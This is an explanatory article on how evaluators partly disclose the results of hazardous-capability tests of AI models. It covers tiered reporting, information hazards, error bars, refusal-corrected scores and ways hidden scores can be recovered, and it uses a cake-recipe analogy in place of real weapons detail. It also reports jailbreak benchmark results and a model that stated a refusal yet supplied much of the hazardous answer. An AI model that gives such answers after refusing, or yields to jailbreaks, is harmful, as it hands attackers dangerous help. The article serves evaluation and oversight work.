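# Partial disclosure techniques for hazardous-capability evaluations

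## What is withheld from an evaluation report, and why

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do or explain things that would help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run them. The results usually reach the public in the system card (also called a model report) that a developer publishes with a new model.

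Publishing a hazardous-capability test in full can help the people evaluators worry about, since a set of weapons questions with expert answers is close to an instruction manual. But if evaluators publish nothing, no one outside the developer can tell a careful test from a careless one. Partial disclosure covers the options in between. Evaluators may publish a total score without the questions, describe their method in general terms, black out parts of an example, substitute safer questions, let others run models against a hidden test, or commit in advance to materials they keep secret.

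The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, distinguishes three main evaluation methods in biology. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-team exercises, experts probe a model interactively as an attacker would. Controlled studies compare people working with the model against people working without it. The disclosure problem is clearest with benchmarks, because anyone who obtains a fixed set of questions can reuse it.

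### The parts of an evaluation

To illustrate what an evaluation report might withhold, suppose a guild of bakers keeps its caramel cake recipe secret, and a developer wants to know whether its model could help an amateur bake a passable copy.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, with what resources and by what route. Here it describes an amateur with an ordinary kitchen who can buy every ingredient but cannot stop the caramel layer from collapsing in the oven. Evaluators can infer a change in risk only if the ability they measure would weaken a bottleneck on the path to harm or make the harm worse, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the founding outline of a group of biological evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018),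 in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that when a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover carries the greatest hazard. A good threat model identifies that piece, so publishing the full model would show an attacker which step is hard.

The next part of the file is the items, which are single questions or tasks, each with an answer key or a grading rubric. The developer writes 120 items, with 40 each on ingredients, oven work and rescuing a collapsing caramel layer. One rescue item reads, "The caramel sinks after ten minutes. What should the baker change first?" and its key reads, "Chill the batter before pouring." The items alone would give a copyist a list of problems to solve. The key adds solutions vetted by experts, so it is often the most dangerous part of the file.

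Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. The developer gives the model a searchable library of cookbooks, lets it try each question several times, and trains one version on pastry manuals. Readers need these details because they can change the score. NTI notes that evaluators who set a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" may get a different result, and that reports do not always mention the setting. But an attacker could use the same details to get more out of the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

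The model's outputs are hazardous because a correct answer reveals the same information as the answer key, and a grader's comment on a wrong answer effectively corrects it. Transcripts can also show which phrasings got past the model's refusals.

The developer then counts the correct answers. The model gets 78 of 120 items right, or 65%: 36 on ingredients, 30 on oven work and only 12 on rescuing the caramel. A copyist learns very little from the total. The breakdown is more useful to them because it shows which parts of the task the model can help with, and a table comparing several models would show which one to use.

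The risk conclusion comes last. Before the test, the developer had decided that 30 correct rescue answers out of 40 would mean that the model could coach an amateur past the hard step. The model got 12, so the developer concludes that the cake is safe for now. A reassuring conclusion reveals almost nothing, while an alarming one can draw attention to the model. The score alone cannot support either conclusion. According to NTI's outline, none of the evaluations it covers measures biological risk directly, and a low score can help rule out an ability only when the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluators elicited it adequately. Twelve out of 40 could mean that the model knows little about caramel or that the developer prompted it badly.

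### Information hazards and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the general problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the dissemination, or potential dissemination, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper separates data hazards, where specific details such as a blueprint create the risk, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a suitably prepared person to work out the rest. In the cake test, the answer key is mainly a data hazard. The threat model is closer to an idea hazard, since a competent baker who learns that the cake depends on the caramel may not need the recipe.

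A publication can create an attention hazard even if it contains nothing new. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor. Bostrom argues that drawing attention to an especially potent method shortens the search, even if the method has been in libraries for decades. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that information is safe to publish just because it is already on the internet. Even a score table with no technical content can create an attention hazard if it singles out a weakly guarded model.

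At least one documented case may show this effect. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, wrote that his side had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing concern about how easy they were to produce. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced the group's interest to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Even so, the message is direct testimony that public worry can reach a hostile group.

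Secrecy can also do harm. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy hindered checking. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases to prevent misuse. When other laboratories later received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had limited the number of groups that could work on countermeasures to a threat that turned out to be smaller than it had looked.

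Evaluators also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with attackers. If a test becomes public, later models may train on it, and their scores then become a poor measure of how they would handle new questions. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, lists this contamination as a reason for withholding, alongside hazardous datasets and adversarial techniques. Commercial interest is another reason, since a developer may have paid a lot for a private benchmark. Outsiders who find a gap in a system card often cannot tell which of these reasons explains it.

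### What an outsider may want to check

Four checks matter to someone reading an evaluation report from outside, and each needs different material.

*Recalculation* means checking that the published figures agree with one another and support the stated comparison, which requires no hazardous content. For the cake test, a reader can confirm that 36, 30 and 12 add up to 78, and that 78 out of 120 is 65%. The reader can also use the number of items to estimate how far chance could have moved the score. If the items are a fair sample of possible questions, 65% on 120 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 73%, so a rival model's 70% would not show that the rival is better.

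*A rerun*, in which someone else runs the same test and compares the scores, requires more. That person needs the items, the answer key, the elicitation settings and access to the same version of the model. This comes close to what the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A critic who writes 120 new caramel questions from a description of the old ones is attempting replication, which involves new data. If a rerun produces a different score, the likely causes are the settings, the grading and the randomness of the model's answers, whereas a replication's score may differ simply because the new questions are harder.

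*The validity check* is a judgement of whether the test measures the ability it is reported to measure. If the rescue items came from a beginners' cookbook, the model could score 40 out of 40 and still be useless to an amateur with a sunken cake, even though all the report's arithmetic was correct. Readers have some reason to want this check even when the evaluators are competent. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These were mostly ordinary benchmarks on subjects such as reasoning and coding, in peer-reviewed papers. Far fewer people can criticize hidden tests, so it would be surprising if those were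 better by default.

*The integrity check* confirms that nobody changed or selected hidden items, thresholds or results after the results were known. Tests have been manipulated in other industries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, cites Volkswagen's emissions tests as an example. Suppose the model had answered 31 rescue items correctly, and the developer then raised the threshold from 30 to 35, or dropped five inconvenient items as "ambiguous". A reader could not detect either change from the final figures. The check requires evidence from before the results were known, or a witness.

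The checks are largely independent of each other. Outsiders who can run their own models against a hidden test can do something like a rerun, but they learn nothing about the test's validity. A full description of the questions lets them assess validity but not rerun the test. The worth of a disclosure technique therefore depends on which of the four checks it still allows and what it reveals to an attacker.

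### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the most explicit attempt to sort the parts of an evaluation by audience. It covers only biology, and under its approach information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information or attention hazard.

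| Tier | Audience | What falls in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; study limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; high-level model enhancements, meaning elicitation\* |
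| 3. Private disclosure | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk marks a category whose tier may change depending on the result. For example, naming the tested model does more harm if the test found an exploitable weakness in it.

Under this scheme, the public would learn that the developer ran a question-and-answer test on cake-making and that the model scored 65%, and would see one suitably edited question. A trusted network would also learn that the caramel is the bottleneck and roughly how the developer prompted the model. Only the developer and a few others who need them for a decision would have the 120 questions and their answer key. Evaluators who use a public benchmark such as WMDP, whose questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge, should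 instead report their methods and results in full.

The boundaries between tiers are less firm than they look in the table. The Forum puts private datasets in the third tier, but its description of in-depth methods in the second also includes datasets too sensitive or proprietary to release, and it notes that sharing private datasets with trusted networks may sometimes be worthwhile. Vulnerabilities can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Many experts wanted elicitation in the public tier, but the Forum left it out because there was no consensus, and suggested that evaluators might publish the hours they spent on it or general principles such as the use of tools.

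Two facts about the source affect how much weight the tiers deserve. The Frontier Model Forum is made up of AI developers (Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024), so the companies whose safety claims outsiders want to check are also proposing how much outsiders should see. The Forum also describes the brief as "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms" and its recommendations as general rather than absolute. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, shows no later edition.

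The basic idea has support elsewhere. Participants at a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing high-level insights broadly and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. The AAIMES Network likewise distinguishes between the public, trusted actors and developers, but its starting point is nearly the opposite of the Forum's. It holds that evaluators should maximize transparency by default and decide deliberately what to hold back. If evaluators are unsure whether a detail is dangerous, the Forum's rule is to withhold it, while the network's rule leans towards disclosing it.

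How much the middle tier adds depends on what trusted parties tell each other. NTI's working group meets by invitation and does not publish its membership, yet its rules limit discussion to information that is already lawfully public and forbid participants to share exact prompts or non-public technical details. Under these rules, the group can compare published methods but lacks the details it would need to rerun anyone's hidden test.

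With the first tier, the general public can recalculate the percentages if the "high-level findings" include the counts behind them, which the brief does not require. The stated question, general method and example item allow part of a validity check. Outsiders can rerun the evaluation only if the benchmark is public. The scheme omits the integrity check, since none of the listed categories covers proof that evaluators fixed their items and thresholds before they saw the results. A developer could therefore follow the brief fully and still have moved the threshold after seeing them.

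## Aggregate scores that readers can still check

An evaluator who wants to reveal as little as possible can publish one percentage and keep every item secret. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, does roughly this. It reports only overall summary statistics so that developers cannot pinpoint particular tasks and optimize their models for them. An overall score also gives an attacker no technical help. The main remaining risk is an attention hazard, since a table of many models shows which one scores highest and which refuses least.

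A bare percentage gives an outsider nothing to check, either. That changes if the evaluator adds a few figures that are just as harmless.

### The figures that belong beside a score

The *number of items* limits a score's precision and helps readers see whether two scores come from the same test. In its 2026 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes its Virology Capabilities Test as 322 questions on practical laboratory work, with a focus on troubleshooting. In the system card for the same model, OpenAI reports using 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. If the longer set contains the shorter one, a model that gets 52.0% on the 322 questions could get anything from 47.8% to 55.8% on the 350, depending on the 28 extra questions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. When evaluators run only part of a test, McCaslin and colleagues ask them to also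 report the full length and explain how they chose the subset.

The scoring rule can change a result more than the choice of model does. In SecureBio's multiple-response tests, a model must select every correct option, so a model that found three of four correct options every time would score zero. The number of attempts matters too. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks, the model scored 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough, according to OpenAI's system card.

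The *number of runs* (complete passes through the test) matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight tests, with ten runs per model on each test. SecureBio reports at least ten runs for its question-and-answer tests.

A *human baseline* lets readers judge whether a score is high if they know who the humans were and how the evaluator summarized their results. OpenAI uses three summaries in one system card: the median expert (22.1%) for the virology questions, the experts' consensus (54%) for a test on published laboratory protocols, and the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) for a test on unpublished protocols. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on the virology questions and fell short of the consensus on published protocols. A group's consensus will usually beat its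 median member, so whether a model appears better or worse than experts may depend partly on the choice of summary.

The number of questions each person answered also matters. SecureBio places GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of experts on all four of its question-and-answer tests, but notes that experts often answered only a subset of the questions. One expert who answered only two questions outscored the model on World Class Bio, a 96-question test of rare specialist knowledge.

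Finally, a *threshold fixed beforehand* lets readers compare the result with a standard that wasn't chosen to fit it. OpenAI says it decided in advance that a 30% jump on a set of biochemistry tests would warrant further investigation. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and its predecessor 30.97%, so readers can confirm that the difference is 1.35 percentage points. They can also see how lenient the threshold was. If 30% means percentage points, the score would have had to almost double to trigger an investigation. Readers have to take OpenAI's word that it set the threshold before the test, unless the company registered it somewhere beforehand.

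### How far chance can move a score

The score on even a well-run test depends partly on luck. The evaluator could have written a different set of equally good questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation in the model's answers prediction noise. The formulas below follow *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population.

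For one run of a test with right-or-wrong answers, the standard error over items is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole population of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. The cake test's 65% on 120 items has a standard error of 4.4 points.

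Variation between runs has its own error. If an evaluator runs the same test K times, the standard error of the average score, as a measure of how the model does on *those particular questions*, is

SE(runs) = (standard deviation of the K run scores) / √K

This can become very small, because it leaves out the choice of questions. The full error over items after K runs is

SE = √((V + W/K) / n)

where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and W is the average variance of its repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs shrink only W. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Going from one run to two removes a third of the total variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. After that, only more questions help.

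Related items need a correction. OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols, TroubleshootingBench, has 52 protocols with three questions each, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong. Statisticians call such groups clusters. To allow for them, the evaluator takes each question's distance above or below the average score and adds up the distances within each cluster, which gives one total per cluster: D₁, D₂ and so on. The clustered standard error is then

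SE = (1/n) × √(D₁² + D₂² + D₃² + …)

If the three answers on each protocol always agreed, the 156 questions would carry only as much information as 52. For a model that scored 36.4%, the standard error would be 3.9 points if the answers were unrelated and 6.7 points if the three on each protocol always agreed. A reader who knows the number of protocols can work out both limits without seeing a question. On DROP, a public reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for related answers within each passage tripled the standard error.

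Comparisons between models need another formula. Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the luck cancels out. The paired standard error of the difference between models A and B is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two models near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison could separate them. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

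Outsiders cannot calculate r for a hidden test, because that requires the result on every question. But the evaluator can publish r or the paired error without revealing anything about the questions, and Miller encourages reports to include both. If a report has neither, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of either score.

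In safety testing, the reassuring result is often that a new model is no better than an old one, but a small test can produce that result because it has too few questions to detect an improvement. Miller calculates, under illustrative assumptions, that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a test with 322 questions can detect a difference of about five points that often.

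In a large table of scores, some differences between models can appear by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 models. If all 20 were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still find a difference in nine or ten pairs on average. SecureBio publishes a dashboard covering nine companies' models and more than a dozen measures, so some of the gaps on it are probably due to chance.

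The error estimates that evaluators report may also be too small. Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines produce estimates 40% to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If an evaluator uses only one prompt wording and one automated grading setup, the estimates can miss the variation that changing either would add.

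### What SecureBio's ± 0.3% covers

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later version scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, over at least ten runs with no refusals. No other model SecureBio had tested scored higher. SecureBio does not define the ±, but a reader can infer most of its meaning.

For a single run, the error over questions would be √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 2.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this most if every question is equally hard for the model, because all the variation then comes from randomness in its answers. Even in that unrealistic case, the error would be 2.8 / √10, or about 0.9 points. Treating the 3,220 answers as separate questions would also give 0.9, but that is a mistake because repeated answers to one question form a cluster. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this. Even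 with equally hard questions, SecureBio would have needed about 86 runs to reach 0.3 points. So the ± almost certainly describes only the variation between runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

It is less clear which measure of that variation SecureBio used. One question is worth 0.31 points. If 0.3 is the standard deviation of the individual runs, a typical run was within about one question of the average, which would be remarkably consistent. If it is the standard error of a ten-run average, a typical run was about three questions off. The standard error seems more likely, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

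On that reading, the model got mostly the same questions right every time, and the full standard error over items is still about 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 57%.

The small and large errors are useful for different purposes. If someone reran the same 322 questions on the same version of the model, a score of 55% would be good evidence, given the ± 0.3, that something in the setup had changed. But most readers want to know how well the model troubleshoots virology experiments in general, and for that they need the 2.6. Wang calls confidence intervals based on prediction noise alone incorrect, except where people care only about the specific questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, evaluators give an uncertainty measure and the number of runs, but not which source of variation the measure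 covers, so a report could meet the standard and still have this problem.

This distinction matters when comparing a new model with an earlier one. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's next flagship scored about 54% on the virology test. The two-point gap between the models looks decisive next to ± 0.3. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, and the gap would be well within the noise. The models presumably answered the same questions, so the paired standard error is the right one to use, but the gap would be significant only if r, the correlation between their scores across questions, were above about 0.92. Outsiders can't calculate r without SecureBio's data.

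Readers can also check the error margins in World Class Bio by arithmetic. SecureBio gives ± 0.6 for GPT-5.5 and ± 3.8 for an older model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which refused about 16% of the test. With ten runs, the standard error between runs for GPT-5.2 Pro should be no more than about 1.7 points, so this model may have had fewer runs, or the ± may mean something other than standard error.

The other doubt concerns GPT-5.5's score. SecureBio reported 53.2% in April, but later put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68% and "about nine percentage points above" GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. If the 96 questions stayed the same, the choice of questions cannot explain the six-point gap, and the variation between runs is far too small to explain it. A different version of the model could. OpenAI notes that the versions SecureBio tested in April differed slightly from the released one, and that SecureBio planned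 to repeat the tests. Different settings or a different treatment of refusals could also explain the gap. Readers can find a mismatch like this by recalculating the scores, but SecureBio would have to explain it.

### Scores for models that refuse

A refusal does not show whether the model knows the answer. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, a dangerous but cautious model looks ignorant. A refusal-corrected score leaves them out:

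refusal-corrected score = correct answers / (items − refusals)

Suppose a second model knows exactly as much about cake as the one in the earlier example, which got 36 ingredient questions, 30 oven questions and 12 caramel-rescue questions right. The second model refuses all 40 rescue questions. Its raw score is 66 out of 120, or 55%, and its refusal-corrected score is 66 out of 80, or 82.5%. It would have scored 65% without refusing, so the raw score is too low and the corrected score is too high. The corrected score is too high because it leaves out the hardest questions.

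An extreme case in SecureBio's report comes from its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher after correction for refusals, but it refused over 90% of the test. With less than a tenth of the answers left, the error over items is more than three times as large as it would be on the full test. More seriously, the remaining questions are not a random sample. They are the ones Opus 4 did not treat as dangerous, and they may have been easier. SecureBio flags the problem by fading the data point for any model that refused more than 25% of the test and adding a warning sign above 90%.

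Evaluators can do more than warn readers about refusals. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI also reports the score that would result if every refusal counted as a success. For the second cake model this gives 106 out of 120, or 88%, so a reader knows that the score without refusals lies between 55% and 88%. An evaluator could also compare two models only on the questions that both answered, which would remove the advantage a model gains by refusing hard ones.

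A score corrected for refusals depends on what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's tests of protein design with AI tools, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then gave much of the answer. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the raw score was above zero. SecureBio's correction drops such runs whatever they scored, so this task had no runs left to average. That is the wrong direction to err in for a hazardous-capability evaluation, because an attacker can ignore the refusal statement and use the answer. A report should therefore give the raw score, the refusal rate and the definition of a refusal alongside any corrected score.

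Refusal rates are also the figures that would most help an attacker choose a model. SecureBio's figures carry less risk than they appear to, because OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the tests, so the rates do not describe the public product.

### The GRIM test

Some published scores are arithmetically impossible, and readers can detect this without the underlying data. The GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether an average of whole-number answers is possible given the stated sample size. Brown and Heathers introduced it in 2017 for psychology, where such averages are common. In *The GRIM Test*, they examined 260 articles and could apply the check to 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible average.

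Readers can check a test score by working out whether any whole number of correct answers gives the published percentage. Suppose the cake developer drops five inconvenient items and reports 78 correct answers out of 115 as 67.8%, but still says the test has 120 items. On 120 items, 81 correct answers give 67.5% and 82 give 68.3%. No whole number gives 67.8%, so either the score or the item count is wrong. Partial credit, excluded refusals and typing errors can also produce impossible figures, so such a figure doesn't prove cheating.

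A single run on 322 items has 323 possible results, from 0 to 322 correct. There are 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0% to 100.0%, so a made-up score would pass the GRIM check only about a third of the time. SecureBio's 52.0% is impossible for a single run, because 167 correct answers give 51.9% and 168 give 52.2%. Averaging over two runs makes about 64% of the percentages possible, and averaging over four or more makes all of them possible, so GRIM cannot rule out 52.0% or any other score as an average over ten runs.

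The evaluator can restore the check without giving up any secrecy. With 3,220 answers, reporting a second decimal would again rule out about two thirds of all possible figures. Publishing the total number of correct answers would be even simpler.

Readers can also use a score to work out details that a report omits. OpenAI's system card gives the UK institute's five-attempt cyber results as 90.5% ± 12.9% for GPT-5.5 and 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4, without a task count. The smallest number of tasks that produces both percentages is 21, with 19 and 15 solved. With 21 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are ± 12.9 and ± 19.8 points (using n − 1 instead of n in the formula), which match the reported margins. These margins therefore almost certainly include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, unlike SecureBio's ± 0.3.

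### Whether the hidden items were good ones

None of these calculations can show that the questions were worth asking. The error over items assumes that the test is a fair sample of a larger population of questions. That population is hypothetical, and when the test is hidden, readers cannot see what the evaluator sampled from. The confidence interval would look the same if all 322 questions covered one narrow technique.

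The expert baseline is similarly ambiguous. A median expert score of 22.1% on virology questions could mean that the questions depend on hard-won laboratory experience, that many of the answer keys are wrong, or that the questions are too vague for an expert to guess what the question writer had in mind. Nothing in SecureBio's report suggests bad keys, but more runs or a smaller standard error would not rule them out. Someone who knows virology would have to read the questions to do that.

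## How finely results are broken down

If an evaluator splits a score by topic and by model, outsiders can learn where it comes from even when they cannot read the questions. Suppose the cake developer also tests two rival models on its 120 questions and publishes the number of correct answers.

| Model | Ingredients (40) | Oven work (40) | Caramel rescue (40) | Total (120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
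| A (the developer's own) | 36 | 30 | 12 | 78 |
| B | 24 | 22 | 32 | 78 |
| C | 33 | 26 | 10 | 69 |
| All three | 93 | 78 | 54 | 225 |

Models A and B both score 65%, but A's points come from questions about ingredients and B's from questions about rescuing the caramel, the step that stops amateurs from copying the cake. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two equally safe, although B is above the developer's threshold of 30 rescue answers. The breakdown corrects that mistake, but it also shows someone trying to copy the cake which model to use.

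### Ways to coarsen the table

The developer could *pool the models* and publish only the bottom row. Readers would still see that caramel is the hardest topic, and a copyist would not know which model to choose. But the average rescue score is 18 out of 40, which looks safe and hides the one model that passed the threshold. The developer can avoid this by publishing each column's best score instead of its average. Readers then learn that some model got 32 rescue questions right, but not which one.

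*Pooling the topics* leaves only the right-hand column. This hides the most sensitive fact in the table, that B is good with caramel, even from everyone who needs to act on it. A total is a poor warning whenever the dangerous topic is a small part of the test. A milder version keeps the topics separate but gives them neutral labels such as "Topic 3", so readers can see how uneven the scores are without learning which step is the bottleneck.

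With *score bands*, the developer reports a range instead of a number. If one boundary is at the threshold, readers learn what they need for the safety decision and little else. However, they cannot distinguish a model with 29 correct rescue answers from one with 5, or see a model gradually approaching the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing risk levels such as medium, high and critical, before and after safeguards, alongside a model's accuracy.

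*Delayed release* means publishing the results in full detail, but later. It works better for weaknesses that a developer can fix than for capabilities, because fixing the safeguards does not remove what the model knows, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Delay does make the name of a closed model less useful to attackers, though. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so after a year an attacker would probably gain little from learning which closed model had been best. But people deciding whether to use that model would have gone a year without the result.

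### The MLCommons rules

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has explained in unusual detail why it stopped breaking down its results where it did. Its benchmark tests safeguards rather than capabilities. It measures how often a model responds unsafely to plain harmful requests and to the same requests presented as jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The difference between the two rates is the model's resilience gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. It sorts the results as follows.

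| Disclosure | Results and materials |
| --- | --- |
| Published for each model | Overall grade; resilience gap |
| Published only as an average over all eight models | Results by hazard category; results by category of jailbreak |
| Withheld from the public | Each model's results by hazard or jailbreak category; the specific jailbreaks, prompts and code; the configuration of the automated judge that grades responses |

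Each grade covers a range of unsafe-response rates. "Excellent" requires a rate of at most 0.1%. The other four grades compare the model's rate with that of a fixed reference model: up to 0.5 times the reference rate is "Very Good", from 0.5 to 1.5 times is "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 times is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". The unsafe-response rates of two models graded "Good" can therefore differ almost threefold. MLCommons also charts each model's share of safe responses, so the grades mainly simplify the results rather than conceal them.

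Even pooled categories show patterns that the overall figure does not. Jailbreaks raised the overall unsafe rate from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 points. By category, the change ranged from −2.64 points for sexual content to 15.11 for violent crimes, where models had given the fewest unsafe responses to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks have the most refusals to overcome where models refuse plain requests most reliably.

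One of their two reasons for not going further is hazard. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged each disclosure by its worst realistic harm rather than its expected harm. They considered how severe and reversible that harm would be, whether the content has lawful uses, how capable the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect averages over all models to remain the most detailed results they publish.

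The same reasoning led MLCommons to a different plan for child sexual exploitation. It was the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that publishing results for each model would help the organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these results in later versions.

The other reason is accuracy, which in this version rules out publishing results for individual models in any category. Following a suggestion from a member organization, MLCommons will publish such results only with margins of error, which it cannot yet calculate properly. With 24 requests per category, one response changes a model's score by about four points. A model that responded unsafely to five of them would score 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 37%. Running many jailbreaks on the same 24 requests produces more responses, but they are clustered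 by request, so they add less information than the same number of independent responses would.

Such an interval would also leave out the judge's errors. According to Maple and colleagues, the judge passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Those rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and under jailbreaks it flagged only 18.65%. The responses used to measure its errors may have been harder to grade, or 37.9% may be the share of flagged responses that were safe. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because MLCommons published the judge's error rates, and the discrepancy supports the decision to hold back finer results.

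MLCommons keeps the complete records for authorized auditors and researchers. So far, one member organization has reviewed how it implemented the jailbreaks.

### Recovering a hidden figure by subtraction

An evaluator who leaves one figure out of a breakdown may not have hidden it. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of 100 items, and the evaluator reports 45% on 80 of them but withholds the score on the remaining 20, which cover the most dangerous topic. The model got 40 items right in total and 36 of the 80, so it got 4 of the hidden 20 right, or 20%. In general,

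hidden score = (N × P − n × p) / (N − n)

where P is the score on all N items and p is the score on the n items that the evaluator reported separately.

The same method works on averages. Maple and colleagues give a mean resilience gap of 7.57 points for all eight models and about 21 points for the three small ones. The five large models must then average (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5, or about −0.5 points, so on average jailbreaks barely affected them. MLCommons publishes each model's gap, so this reveals no secret, but a reader could calculate it from only the two averages and the number of models in each group.

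Readers can also work out a withheld score by subtracting the totals in one publication from those in a later one. If the cake developer reports 54 correct rescue answers out of 120 for three pooled models, then adds a fourth and reports 90 out of 160, the new model got 36 out of 40. A company with a model in a pool can subtract its own score, which reveals the competitor's score if the pool has only two models.

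Statistical agencies face the same problem when one cell in a table would identify a person or a business. They usually suppress a second cell as well, a technique called complementary suppression. In the cake table, hiding only B's 32 rescue answers doesn't work, because a reader can recover the number from B's total (78 − 24 − 22 = 32). If the developer also hides B's oven score, a reader can still recover it from the rescue column's total (54 − 12 − 10 = 32). The developer therefore has to hide the oven and rescue scores of both A and B. A reader can then work out only that B's rescue score is between 14 and 40, and can't tell whether it passed the threshold of 30.

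To protect one score, the developer has hidden four of nine, including the reassuring 12 for its own model. The remedy can also fail when protection matters most. If B had answered 110 questions correctly, including 36 on ingredients, its two hidden scores would add up to 74 out of 80. Neither can exceed 40, so each would have to be at least 34, and the reader would know that B had passed.

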